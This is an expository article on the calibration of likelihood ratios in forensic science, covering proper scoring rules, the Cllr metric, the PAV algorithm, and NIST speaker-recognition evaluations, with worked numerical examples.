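# Calibration of likelihood ratios: testing whether stated evidential strength matches actual strength

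## Likelihood ratios, calibration and scoring rules

A likelihood ratio (LR) measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. An LR of 100 means that the evidence is 100 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, an LR of 1/100 means the reverse, and an LR of 1 means that the evidence favours neither. Forensic scientists report LRs when they compare a recorded voice, a fragment of glass or a trace of DNA with a known sample, and software now often computes the LR for them. If a system is calibrated, users can take its LRs at face value, because an output of 100, for example, occurs 100 times as often when the first hypothesis is true as when the second is.

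Write H1 and H2 for the two hypotheses. In forensic work H1 usually puts two items down to the same source (the voice on the threatening call is the suspect's) and H2 puts them down to different sources. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence* (1985), uses a simpler case: a die that is either loaded, so that it lands on six a third of the time (H1), or fair (H2). A six has probability 1/3 under H1 and 1/6 under H2, so its LR is 2. Any other result has an LR of (2/3)/(5/6), or 0.8. The LR acts on a belief through the odds form of Bayes' rule,

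posterior odds = LR × prior odds,

where the odds of a proposition with probability p are p/(1 − p). Somebody who starts at even odds and sees two sixes in a row ends at 4 to 1 that the die is loaded, a probability of 0.8.

In court, a forensic expert supplies the LR and the judge or jury, at least in theory, multiplies it by the prior odds. The prior odds depend on everything else in the case and are outside the expert's remit, as Hannig and Iyer explain in *Testing for calibration discrepancy of reported likelihood ratios in forensic science* (2021). Suppose the other evidence puts the prior odds at 1 to 100 and the expert reports an LR of 1,000. The posterior odds are then 10 to 1, a probability of 0.91. If the actual LR is only 10, the posterior odds should be 1 to 10, a probability of 0.09. Even if the jury multiplies correctly, it cannot tell from the reported LR alone which posterior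 odds are right.

Such errors arise because software has to estimate the two probabilities from a statistical model. As Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025) point out in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*, the model may not match the true distribution of the data. Hannig and Iyer add that two systems can give quite different LRs for the same evidence because they extract different features, use different models, or were trained on different data.

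### The LR of the LR is the LR

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) considers a forecaster who states a probability of rain each day. The forecaster is well calibrated if ρ(x) = x for every forecast x he uses, where ρ(x) is the share of days with forecast x on which it rains. In an example from *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026), rain follows a 70% forecast only 60% of the time, so the forecaster overstates the chance of rain.

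An LR is not a probability, and no share of cases can equal 100. But one can still collect all the cases in which a system output some value r and ask how often that value came up under each hypothesis. Let g(r) be the density of the output r when H1 is true, meaning roughly its relative frequency, and f(r) its density when H2 is true. The system is calibrated if

g(r)/f(r) = r for every value r that it outputs.

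The left-hand side is the actual LR, with the system's output as the evidence, and the right-hand side is the stated LR. This is why the definition is usually given as "the LR of the LR is the LR".

*Measuring calibration of likelihood-ratio systems* (Vergeer, van Schaik and Sjerps, 2021) gives an example of a poorly calibrated system. The system makes 100 comparisons in which H1 is true and 100 in which H2 is true, and it outputs an LR of 10 in 50 of the H1 comparisons and 90 of the H2 comparisons. The actual LR of that output is 0.50/0.90, or 0.56, so a value that should move a juror considerably towards H1 is actually slight evidence for H2.

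LRs are calibrated exactly when the posterior probabilities computed from them are calibrated. A user with prior odds θ who takes the output r at face value gets posterior odds of rθ. By Bayes' rule, the actual odds among cases with this output are θ × g(r)/f(r). The two are equal exactly when g(r)/f(r) = r. Hannig and Iyer state this as a lemma, and Noé and colleagues derive the same result using logarithms. Because θ cancels, posterior probabilities that are calibrated at one prior strictly between 0 and 1 are calibrated at every prior.

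Suppose a calibrated system outputs an LR of 10 in 5% of H1 cases and 0.5% of H2 cases. Among 10,000 cases of each kind, the output occurs 500 times with H1 true and 50 times with H2 true, which is 10 to 1. Now let H1 be rare, with 100 cases against 10,000. The output occurs 5 times with H1 true and 50 times with H2 true, and the odds of 1 to 10 are again ten times the prior odds of 1 to 100. By contrast, a forecaster who learned to give calibrated probabilities of rain in a wet city will overstate the chance of rain in a desert if they give the same probabilities for the same signs in the sky. The user of an LR supplies the base rate separately, but the LR still depends on how the evidence is distributed under each hypothesis. If the recordings get noisier, for example, g and f change, and an output of 10 may no longer be ten times as frequent under H1 as under H2.

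### Calibrated systems can be useless

A system that outputs an LR of 1 for every comparison is perfectly calibrated. The output occurs in all H1 cases and all H2 cases, so the ratio of the two frequencies is 1, as stated. But the system is worthless because it lacks discrimination, the ability to separate cases in which H1 is true from cases in which H2 is true. DeGroot and Fienberg describe a weather forecaster with the same flaw, who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day.

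Forecasts can also separate wet days from dry ones perfectly and still be miscalibrated. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. One forecaster always says 0.3, and another always says 1 for rainy days and 0 for dry days. The average of their forecasts is 0.65 on every rainy day and 0.15 on every dry day. Both numbers are wrong, because it always rains when the average is 0.65 and never when it is 0.15. DeGroot and Fienberg use this pair to show that averaging two calibrated forecasters can spoil the calibration.

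Between the useless system and the perfect one lies a whole family of calibrated systems, and the textbook example has a short derivation, here after van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*. Work with the natural logarithm of the LR, x = ln r. The calibration condition becomes

g(x) = eˣ f(x),

so that either distribution fixes the other completely. Suppose that x follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance s² when H2 is true. Multiplying its density by eˣ adds x to the exponent, and completing the square gives

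x − (x − m)²/2s² = −(x − m − s²)²/2s² + (m + s²/2).

The first term on the right belongs to another normal distribution, with mean m + s² and the same variance, and the second is a constant. Because g is a density and must integrate to 1, the constant must be zero, so m = −s²/2. In this calibrated Gaussian pair, the log-LRs therefore have mean −s²/2 when H2 is true and +s²/2 when H1 is true, with variance s² in both cases.

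The only free parameter left is s, which measures discrimination. By symmetry, the share of misleading evidence (an LR above 1 when H2 is true, or below 1 when H1 is true) is the same under both hypotheses and equals the area under the standard normal curve below −s/2. *Bi-Gaussianized calibration of likelihood ratios* (Morrison, 2024) plots the pairs for s from 1 to 4 and gives each pair's Cllr, a logarithmic penalty on LRs (lower is better).

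| s | Median LR when H1 is true | Share of misleading LRs | Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 31% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 16% | 0.52 |
| 3 | 90 | 7% | 0.24 |
| 4 | about 3,000 | 2% | 0.09 |

All four systems are perfectly calibrated. The weakest favours the wrong hypothesis in nearly a third of cases, but the LRs in those cases are small, and a user would gain nothing by adjusting them. Misleading evidence therefore does not in itself show that a system is miscalibrated. The table also shows how two calibrated systems can give different LRs for the same pair of recordings. One system extracts more information from the recordings than the other, and each LR correctly reflects the strength of the information its system extracted.

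LRs from a single calibrated system can vary widely. Good works out a case where the average log-LR in favour of the true hypothesis corresponds to a factor of 40. The LR has a one in six chance of exceeding about 630, a one in six chance of falling below 2.5, and a one in 740 chance of favouring the false hypothesis by more than 100 to 1.

Real LRs need not follow normal distributions. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer note that mixtures of Gaussian pairs and certain pairs of gamma distributions also satisfy the condition. The normal case is popular because it is easy to handle and because the scores of some speaker recognition systems are close to normal.

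### From a theorem to a requirement

These results are older than the use of the word "calibration" in this sense. Alan Turing worked them out in 1940 or 1941 for a codebreaking procedure called Banburismus. Good, who was his main statistical assistant in 1941, described them decades later in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979). Turing called the LR the "factor in favour of a hypothesis", and answered "I suppose so" when Good remarked that the idea was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem. He measured the factor's base-10 logarithm in bans, named after Banbury, the town where the sheets used in the procedure were printed. A tenth of a ban is a deciban, which Good took to be about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can perceive.

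The logarithm of the factor was later called the "weight of evidence". Good's *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, released by the US National Security Agency in 2011, credits Turing with the theorem that the weight of evidence supplied by a weight of evidence is that same weight, and with the link between mean and variance in the normal case. The normal result was published in radar research. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) asked how a receiver should decide whether a voltage is pure noise or a signal plus noise, again a choice between two hypotheses. The phrase "the likelihood ratio of the likelihood ratio is the likelihood ratio" seems to come from Theodore Birdsall. Morrison cites it from 1973, but Noé and colleagues trace it to 1966.

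For Turing and Good, the statement was a theorem. If both hypotheses specify exactly how probable each piece of evidence is, then every piece with an LR of r is r times as probable under H1 as under H2, and so is the total probability of all such pieces. Software computes its LR from a model, and the proof holds only if the model is right, so for software the statement is a requirement to test.

### Calibration data and validation data

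Few systems produce calibrated LRs unaided. Most produce a score, a raw number that tends to be higher when H1 is true, and a further step turns the score into an LR. Morrison likens this step to adjusting a set of scales until the readout equals the mass in the pan. In one of his examples the scores follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred on 3 for different-source pairs and on 6 for same-source pairs. Dividing the second density by the first and taking logarithms gives

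ln LR = 3 × score − 13.5.

A score of 6 becomes a log-LR of 4.5, a score of 3 becomes −4.5, and the standard deviation triples, which gives the calibrated Gaussian pair with s = 3. A function of this kind is called a calibration transform. This one keeps the cases in their original order, so it changes what the numbers mean but not the system's discrimination.

Except in constructed examples, the two score distributions are unknown, so developers estimate them from calibration data, a set of comparisons with known answers. To test whether the finished system is calibrated, they need validation data, a second set of such comparisons not used for fitting.

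The theorem above shows why. If one computes an LR from a model and uses the same model to calculate how often that LR should occur under each hypothesis, the check always succeeds, however badly the model describes the world. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer therefore judge calibration by the frequencies observed in an independent set of trials. They fitted the transform to 427,375 trials from a 2008 speaker recognition evaluation and tested it on about ten million trials from the 2010 evaluation.

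Testing on the calibration data brings back some of the same circularity. Suppose ten same-source comparisons in a small collection happen to score higher than every different-source comparison. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm (PAV), which finds the best-fitting monotonic map from scores to probabilities, gives those ten an infinite LR because no different-source pair scored as high. No other assignment could perform better on these data. But if a different-source pair in casework has an equally high score, the system will report infinite support for the wrong hypothesis. Morrison's *In the context of forensic casework, are there meaningful metrics* (2021) therefore recommends fitting a transform with few adjustable parameters to calibration data, then testing it on validation data.

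Chance can still affect the result when the two sets are kept apart. Hannig and Iyer criticise the established measures of calibration for ignoring sampling variability, which leaves open whether an observed deviation is real or due to chance. The definition compares two densities at every value of r, but a finite collection has only a few outputs near any one value. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer concede that their condition does not specify how to estimate the densities or quantify the disagreement.

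### Proper scoring rules

One way around the difficulty is to penalise each statement separately and average the penalties. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a stated probability p once the outcome is known. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. Under the Brier rule, named after the meteorologist who proposed it in 1950, the penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not.

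A rule is proper if stating the true probability minimises the expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. For the logarithmic rule the proof takes a few lines. Let the true probability be q, strictly between 0 and 1. The expected penalty for stating p is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

and its derivative is

L′(p) = −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (p − q)/(p(1 − p)).

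This is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the penalty falls until p reaches q and then rises, making p = q the only minimum. For the Brier rule, the expected penalty expands to (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest at p = q.

It is easy to choose a scoring rule that is not proper. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the stated probability of rain and the outcome, counted as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% then expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%, and so does best by exaggerating.

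Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, recommend proper rules because they encourage forecasters to be honest. This reason does not apply to software, and DeGroot and Fienberg doubt that even human forecasters try to maximise their expected score. They use the rules to compare forecasters. Another reason to use proper rules is their connection to decisions. Foster and Hart show in *Proper Calibeating* (2026) that anyone who chooses the best action based on a forecast and bears the consequences is in effect applying a proper scoring rule to it, with the loss from the action as the penalty.

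The two standard scoring rules, Brier and logarithmic, differ in how severely they penalize confident mistakes. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it a probability of one in a thousand and another gave it one in a million. Their Brier penalties are almost the same, at 0.998 and 0.999998, but their logarithmic penalties are 6.9 and 13.8. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and it is infinite if a forecaster gave the event a probability of zero. This severity is a reason to prefer the logarithmic rule in fields where LRs run into the millions, but it also means that one bad case can dominate an average.

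To score an LR, one chooses prior odds, uses them to convert the LR into a posterior probability, and penalises that probability with a scoring rule. A natural benchmark is the penalty for ignoring the evidence and stating the prior probability, which is equivalent to always reporting an LR of 1. Vergeer (2026), in *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems*, uses strictly proper scoring rules in this way to compare several classes of LR system with one another and with the use of prior odds alone.

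### Splitting a score into calibration and discrimination

Under a proper scoring rule, the average penalty can be split into a part due to miscalibration and a part that would remain if the forecasts were calibrated. For example, suppose a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain on 50 days, and it rained on 30 of them. On another 50 days the forecast was 20%, and it rained on 10. By the formula above, the average Brier penalty is (0.7 − 0.6)² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.25 for the first group and 0 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the second. The average over all 100 days is 0.205.

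The calibration part of this total is 0.005. It comes from saying 70% where 60% was right, and relabelling the forecasts would remove it. The other 0.200 would remain, because it reflects how well the forecaster separated days when rain was more likely from days when it was less likely. DeGroot and Fienberg call this quality refinement, and it plays the role of discrimination. A forecaster who said 40% every day, the overall frequency of rain, would have a calibration part of zero but a worse total, 0.240 rather than 0.205, so the miscalibrated forecaster is still more useful.

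The same split works for every proper rule. Among the days with forecast x, the average penalty depends only on x and on the observed frequency ρ(x). It equals the penalty for stating ρ(x) plus an extra penalty for stating x instead. Under a proper rule the extra penalty is never negative, and under a strictly proper rule it is zero only if x = ρ(x). Averaged over all days, the extra penalties form the calibration part and the rest forms the refinement part. With the logarithmic rule, the record above gives 0.598, of which 0.011 is calibration and 0.587 is refinement. Foster and Hart credit the split for the Brier rule to Sanders, to Murphy and to DeGroot and Fienberg, in papers from 1963 to 1983, and they prove it for proper rules in general. They also interpret the calibration part, computed with the scoring rule that a given decision problem induces, as the regret from acting on the forecasts,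 which is the loss that better labels on the same forecasts would have avoided.

A small calibration term in the Brier score is weak evidence of skill. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does, by suitably randomising the forecasts. Foster and Hart conclude in *Calibeating* that one should test expertise by the whole Brier score.

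Refinement depends more on the choice of scoring rule than calibration does. Foster and Hart show that if forecasts become calibrated under the Brier rule, they become calibrated under every bounded proper rule. Their proof does not cover the logarithmic rule, which is unbounded. Refinement does not carry over between rules. They construct two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts, one of which does at least as well as the other under the Brier rule but worse under a different proper rule. DeGroot and Fienberg had already found that refinement ranks calibrated forecasters only partially. One forecaster is more refined than another if adding random noise to the first one's forecasts can reproduce the second one's, and for many pairs this works in neither direction. Ranking such a pair requires choosing a scoring rule, and therefore deciding which mistakes matter most.

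## Speaker recognition: one number for calibration and discrimination

Speaker verification software compares two recordings to determine whether they contain the same person's voice. For years the field decided by convention which errors mattered most. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has run public evaluations of the technology since 1996, assigned a fixed weight to each type of error, and teams competed for the lowest weighted total. Brümmer and du Preez (2006) proposed the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, in *Application-independent evaluation of speaker detection*. It scores the LRs themselves, without those fixed weights, and its use has since spread from speaker recognition to much of forensic science.

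### A single decision threshold

In the plan for its 2006 evaluation, NIST (2006) charged 10 for a miss (rejecting the right speaker) and 1 for a false alarm (accepting somebody else), and assumed that the right speaker was present in 1% of cases. A system's cost was therefore

cost = 10 × 0.01 × miss rate + 1 × 0.99 × false alarm rate.

With these priors and costs, a comparison should be accepted when its LR is above 0.99/0.10, or 9.9. But the teams did not need to know the LRs. They submitted a yes or no for each comparison along with a confidence score, and only the order of the scores mattered. A team could find the score that had given the lowest cost on older recordings and use it as the threshold, whether that score was 0.3 or 4,000.

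Such a system is of little help to anyone with different priors or costs. A bank where 99% of callers are who they say they are, and where admitting an impostor costs 100 times as much as turning away a customer, should accept callers with an LR above about 1. An investigator who is looking for one voice among 10,000 recordings, and who considers the two errors equally serious, needs an LR of about 10,000. If the system outputs calibrated LRs, both can calculate their thresholds and apply them immediately. If it outputs arbitrary scores tuned to a threshold of 9.9, each has to find the right cutoff by testing the system on recordings of known speakers.

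NIST's cost was sensitive to calibration, but only at one operating point. The equal error rate, another popular measure, is not sensitive to calibration. It is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate, and the evaluator finds this threshold after seeing the right answers. NIST remarked when reporting its 2005 evaluation results that the measure "inherently assumes an optimal calibration".

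For 2006, NIST suggested that teams submit LRs as their confidence scores. It computed Cllr for those that did, but the fixed cost remained the primary measure.

### From the logarithmic score to Cllr

Cllr is the logarithmic penalty from the previous section, applied to LRs at even prior odds. With even odds, an LR of r gives a posterior probability of p = r/(1 + r). If H1 is true, the penalty is −log₂ p, which equals log₂(1 + 1/r). If H2 is true, it is −log₂(1 − p), which equals log₂(1 + r). Averaging the penalties separately for the N₁ same-speaker and the N₂ different-speaker comparisons, and giving each average half the weight, yields

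Cllr = ½ [ (1/N₁) Σ log₂(1 + 1/r) + (1/N₂) Σ log₂(1 + r) ],

where the first sum runs over the same-speaker comparisons and the second over the different-speaker ones. Because of the separate averages, the result does not depend on how many comparisons of each kind the test happens to contain. This matters in speaker recognition, where a few hundred recordings yield far more different-speaker pairs than same-speaker pairs.

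A system that always outputs an LR of 1 has a penalty of log₂ 2 = 1 for every comparison, so its Cllr is 1. A system that gives an infinite LR to every same-speaker pair and an LR of 0 to every other pair has a Cllr of 0. Cllr has no upper limit. Because the logarithms are base 2, it is measured in bits. Someone with even prior odds lacks one bit of information about whether the speakers are the same, and Cllr is the average number of bits they still lack after taking the LR at face value. If Cllr is above 1, they would have done better to ignore the system.

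The formula seems to have nothing to do with decisions, but it is also an average cost over every possible decision threshold. The argument is short in the notation of Brümmer and du Preez (2013), in *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules*. Consider a user who accepts H1 when its posterior probability p exceeds a threshold η. This is the best policy for someone to whom a miss costs 1/η and a false alarm costs 1/(1 − η), since the expected cost of rejecting is then p/η, the expected cost of accepting is (1 − p)/(1 − η), and the two are equal at p = η. Now imagine users with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, all of whom receive the same p. If H1 is true, those with thresholds above p wrongly reject it, and their costs add up to

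∫ₚ¹ dη/η = −ln p.

If H2 is true, those with thresholds below p wrongly accept H1, and their costs add up to

∫₀ᵖ dη/(1 − η) = −ln(1 − p).

These are the two logarithmic penalties. Dividing by ln 2 converts them to bits. Since ln 2 is also the average loss for users with no evidence and even prior odds, Cllr is the average loss for users of the system as a fraction of their average loss without it. NIST's detection cost corresponds to putting all the weight on a single threshold.

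The penalty can also be written in terms of error rates. Suppose every user assigns equal costs to the two errors, but their prior odds vary. If the error rate is plotted against the logarithm of the prior odds, Cllr is the area under the curve divided by the area under the corresponding curve for users without evidence. NIST planned to publish graphs of this kind in 2006 to show for which applications a system was well calibrated.

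The average over thresholds also explains why Cllr penalizes extreme errors so severely. Suppose a system gives a different-speaker pair an LR of one million. About two thirds of the penalty comes from users with thresholds above 0.99, who act on H1 only when nearly sure because a false alarm carries a loss of at least 100. Few of the imagined users have such high thresholds, but with an LR of one million, almost all of those who do will wrongly act on H1 and incur that loss.

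### Eight comparisons

Suppose a system outputs LRs of 100, 20, 5 and 0.5 for four same-speaker comparisons, and 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 8 for four different-speaker comparisons. The penalties are as follows.

| Same-speaker LR | Penalty | Different-speaker LR | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| 20 | 0.070 | 0.1 | 0.138 |
| 5 | 0.263 | 0.2 | 0.263 |
| 0.5 | 1.585 | 8 | 3.170 |
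| Average | 0.483 | Average | 0.896 |

Cllr is the average of 0.483 and 0.896, or 0.690, so the system does better than one that always reports an LR of 1. Most of its penalty comes from the two misleading LRs, especially the LR of 8.

At NIST's threshold of 9.9, the same system accepts two of the four same-speaker pairs and none of the four different-speaker pairs. Replacing every LR above the threshold with a million and every LR below it with 9 changes neither the decisions nor the detection cost under the 2006 rules. But Cllr rises to 1.70, because the system now reports an LR of 9 in favour of the same speaker for all four different-speaker pairs. A user with a threshold of 5 would accept all four.

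### Separating calibration from discrimination with PAV

A Cllr of 0.690 could come from a system that doesn't tell speakers apart very well, or from one that does but gives the wrong likelihood ratios. To find out which, we can use the correct answers to calculate the lowest Cllr possible if the outputs were replaced with new likelihood ratios without reversing the order of any two outputs. The pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm finds the best replacements.

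The algorithm first sorts the outputs and gives each comparison the probability that fits it best on its own, which is 1 for a same-speaker pair and 0 for a different-speaker pair. Wherever a value is followed by a lower one, the algorithm pools the two and replaces both with the proportion of same-speaker pairs in the pool. It repeats this with neighbouring pools until no value is followed by a lower one.

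| Stated LR | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same speaker? | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pool 5 and 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| LR after PAV | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | ∞ | ∞ |

At first, the only violation is between 5 and 8. Pooling them gives 1/2, which is lower than the 1 assigned to 0.5 on their left, so 0.5 must join the pool too. Two of the pool's three members are same-speaker pairs, so its value is 2/3.

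The last step divides out the prior odds. A probability of 2/3 means odds of 2 to 1. The test has four comparisons of each kind, so the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the LR is 2. The definition of calibration gives the same LR directly, because the pool holds half of the same-speaker pairs and a quarter of the different-speaker pairs, and 0.50/0.25 is 2.

Cllr after PAV is called Cllr-min, and it measures the loss from imperfect discrimination. The two same-speaker pairs with infinite LRs and the three different-speaker pairs with LRs of 0 now have no penalty. The other two same-speaker pairs have a penalty of log₂ 1.5 = 0.585 each, and the remaining different-speaker pair has a penalty of log₂ 3 = 1.585. The average penalty is 0.292 for all same-speaker pairs and 0.396 for all different-speaker pairs, and Cllr-min is the mean of these two averages, 0.344. The difference between Cllr and Cllr-min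 is Cllr-cal, which measures the loss from imperfect calibration. Here it is 0.345, calculated from unrounded values, so the two losses are almost equal.

Pooling works because, under a proper scoring rule, the penalty for a group of comparisons never falls as its common label moves away from the group's true share. If the ideal labels for two neighbouring groups are in the wrong order, the best permitted solution is therefore to move the labels towards each other until they meet, and the best common label is the share in the combined group. This argument applies to any proper rule. Statisticians had known since 1955 that PAV is optimal for the logarithmic rule. Brümmer and du Preez proved that the same labels are optimal for a broad class of proper rules, including the cost at any single threshold, and that the LRs are optimal whatever prior odds one assumes. Changing the prior multiplies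 the odds in every pool by the same factor, and the last step of the algorithm divides by that factor.

Evaluators often report the minimum detection cost, which is the lowest cost a system could have had with the best threshold for the test data. The proof implies that this equals the cost after applying PAV and then using the theoretical threshold. The gap between the actual and the minimum detection cost is therefore a one-threshold version of Cllr-cal.

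The zeros and infinities in the last row of the table are the small-collection artefact described in the previous section, and eight comparisons are too few to justify them. Even if a quarter of all same-speaker pairs scored 0.2 or lower, a sample of four would have a 32% chance of containing none. About 0.06 of the Cllr-cal of 0.345 comes from these five extreme values, and the other 0.28 depends on three comparisons. *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (2021) warns that Cllr-min can be too optimistic on small sets, which makes Cllr-cal too high.

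To produce LRs for speaker recognition, Brümmer and du Preez fitted transforms that were smoother than PAV and had few parameters. They used PAV only as a benchmark, since no other monotonic transform can do better on the evaluation data.

### What Cllr does not show

A Cllr below 1 means that the LRs are useful on average at even prior odds, but they may still be miscalibrated. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *Assessing LR system performance*, a documentation page for the institute's software, demonstrates this with simulated data. The scores follow normal distributions with means of +1 under H1 and −1 under H2 and a standard deviation of 1. The page fits a calibration transform to half of the 2,000 scores, tests it on the other half, and then distorts the resulting LRs in four ways.

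| LRs | Cllr | Cllr-min | Cllr-cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.022 |
| Squared | 0.606 | 0.485 | 0.121 |
| Square roots | 0.586 | 0.485 | 0.101 |
| Multiplied by 100 | 2.000 | 0.485 | 1.515 |
| Divided by 100 | 2.128 | 0.485 | 1.643 |

Cllr-min is the same under every distortion because none of them changes the order of the LRs. Squaring the LRs is a serious error that turns an LR of 100 into 10,000, but it raises Cllr to only 0.606. That is better than the 0.85 of the perfectly calibrated but weak Gaussian system in the previous section, so Cllr alone is not enough to distinguish a good system with exaggerated LRs from a well-calibrated one with poor recordings.

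Cllr-cal detects the distortion but not its direction. It is about the same whether the LRs are squared, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, or replaced by their square roots, which makes it look weaker. It is also about the same whether the LRs are multiplied or divided by 100, although multiplying favours the hypothesis that two samples share a source and dividing favours the alternative, a difference that matters greatly to a defendant. To see which way the LRs err, and in what range, one has to plot the LRs after PAV against the original ones. Points below the diagonal show LRs that were too high, and points above it show LRs that were too low.

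A single comparison can dominate Cllr. In the example with eight comparisons, the different-speaker pair with an LR of 8 accounts for 57% of Cllr. If its LR had been a million, Cllr would have been 2.78. Larger tests reduce this effect but don't eliminate it. Among 1,000 different-speaker pairs, one LR of a million adds 0.01 to Cllr, which is 2% of the total if Cllr is 0.5 but half of it if Cllr is 0.02.

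Such severity is arguably justified, since an LR of a million for the wrong person could convict them. But the penalty applies only if the test happens to include a different-speaker pair that receives such an LR. Suppose a system reports a million whenever the actual LR is 1,000. At most one different-speaker pair in 1,000 can produce that output, because otherwise the actual LR would be lower. A test with 200 different-speaker pairs therefore has at least an 82% chance of containing no such pair. If it contains none, the exaggeration slightly improves Cllr, because the penalty for same-speaker pairs with this output falls from 0.0014 to almost nothing. So a low Cllr on a small test is poor evidence that very large LRs are right.

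Cllr also assumes even prior odds and weights errors in both directions equally. Van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, say it is debatable whether this is appropriate in forensic work, where wrongly supporting the prosecution may be worse than wrongly supporting the defence. Empirical cross-entropy plots show the penalty at other prior odds, and the newer devPAV measures calibration alone.

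### No general standard for a good value

The scale has fixed points at 0 and 1, but researchers who obtain a Cllr of 0.3 often wonder whether it is good. To find out what values to expect, van Lierop and colleagues searched for publications on automated and semi-automated forensic LR systems from April 2006 to October 2022. They found 136, of which 80 reported Cllr or a plot showing it. Of these 80, 45 also gave Cllr-min. For the other 35, a reader cannot separate miscalibration from weak discrimination.

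Fields differ greatly in how often they use Cllr. It appears in 93% of the publications on speaker recognition, 81% of those on glass, paint and other materials, half of those on fingermarks, and none of those on DNA, the third-largest group. The review suggests that DNA comparisons often discriminate so well that Cllr would be close to zero for every system, and that habit may also be a reason. Outside speaker recognition, a high percentage can reflect the preference of very few people. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* calls Cllr the established standard for behavioural biometrics and notes that every publication on writing style in the review used it, but according to van Lierop and colleagues, the same author or authors wrote all of those publications.

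The reported values vary too much within each field to set a standard. For speaker recognition, the values in the review's table range from 0.009, for 297 Japanese men, to 0.98, for 64 young men speaking standard Chinese. For glass they range from 0.007 to 0.72, and for faces from 0.002 to 1.66. Materials tend to have lower values than voices, and signatures are mostly around 0.6. But the choice of test data may matter more than the method. One publication on face comparison used proficiency tests from seven years and obtained values from 0.12 on the 2011 test to 1.66 on the 2020 test, with three of the seven above 1. Another used four of the same tests. It did worse than the first on the 2011 test, with 0.43 against 0.12, but better on the 2017 test, with 0.50 against 0.69.

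Van Lierop and colleagues had to make choices that affect these ranges. Where a publication gave several values, they took the one whose test conditions most resembled casework, and they admit this judgement is subjective. Where several models were tested on the same data, they kept the best one. For many fields they found only one or two values.

More data would narrow the ranges, but a universal cut-off would still be a mistake, because even a calibrated system has a high Cllr when the evidence is weak. The review's table lists a glass system with a Cllr of 0.29 and a Cllr-min of 0.079, and a speaker recognition system with 0.674 and 0.658. A cut-off of 0.5 would accept the first and reject the second, even though miscalibration adds 0.21 to the first system's Cllr and only 0.016 to the second's. A system for comparing Italian signatures is a more extreme example, with a Cllr of 0.655 and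 a Cllr-min of 0.021. It separated genuine signatures from forgeries almost perfectly, and nearly all of its Cllr came from miscalibration that a better calibration transform might have corrected.

Cllr values are easier to interpret when several systems are tested on the same data, which is why van Lierop and colleagues call for public benchmarks. Speaker recognition already has one, forensic_eval_01, which eight entries in the review list as their data source. Their Cllr values range from 0.208 to 0.674. Two systems have similar values, 0.246 and 0.255, but their Cllr-min values are 0.189 and 0.124. The second system discriminates better, but its poorer calibration offsets that advantage.

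### Recent evaluations

NIST still does not rank speaker recognition systems by Cllr, but it now tests calibration more directly than in 2006. Its most recent evaluation, in 2024, had 11 teams from 26 sites (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025, *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*). The evaluation plan (NIST, 2024) required every system to output the natural logarithm of an LR, and NIST made the decisions itself. It treated the two types of error as equally serious and used two priors, 0.01 and 0.005, which correspond to LR thresholds of 99 and 199. The main score is the average of the expected error rates under these priors, each scaled so that a system without information gets 1. Teams can no longer choose a threshold to suit an arbitrary score. If a system's LRs are ten times too high, it will accept pairs whose actual LR is about 10 at the threshold of 99, and its expected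 error rate will rise.

NIST also computes the minimum detection cost, so that a system's actual cost can be compared with the lowest it could have had. But two thresholds so close together test only a small part of the scale. A system could report an LR of 50 for every pair it would otherwise have rejected and keep the same score, though its Cllr would be very poor. For the audio track, NIST averages the score over eight combinations of speaker sex, recording source and language, so that good calibration on the most common combination cannot hide poor calibration on the others. Teams have adapted to this, and *Analysis of the ABC Classification Backends for NIST SRE24* (Cumani, Silnova and colleagues, 2025) examines calibration that takes the recording conditions into account.

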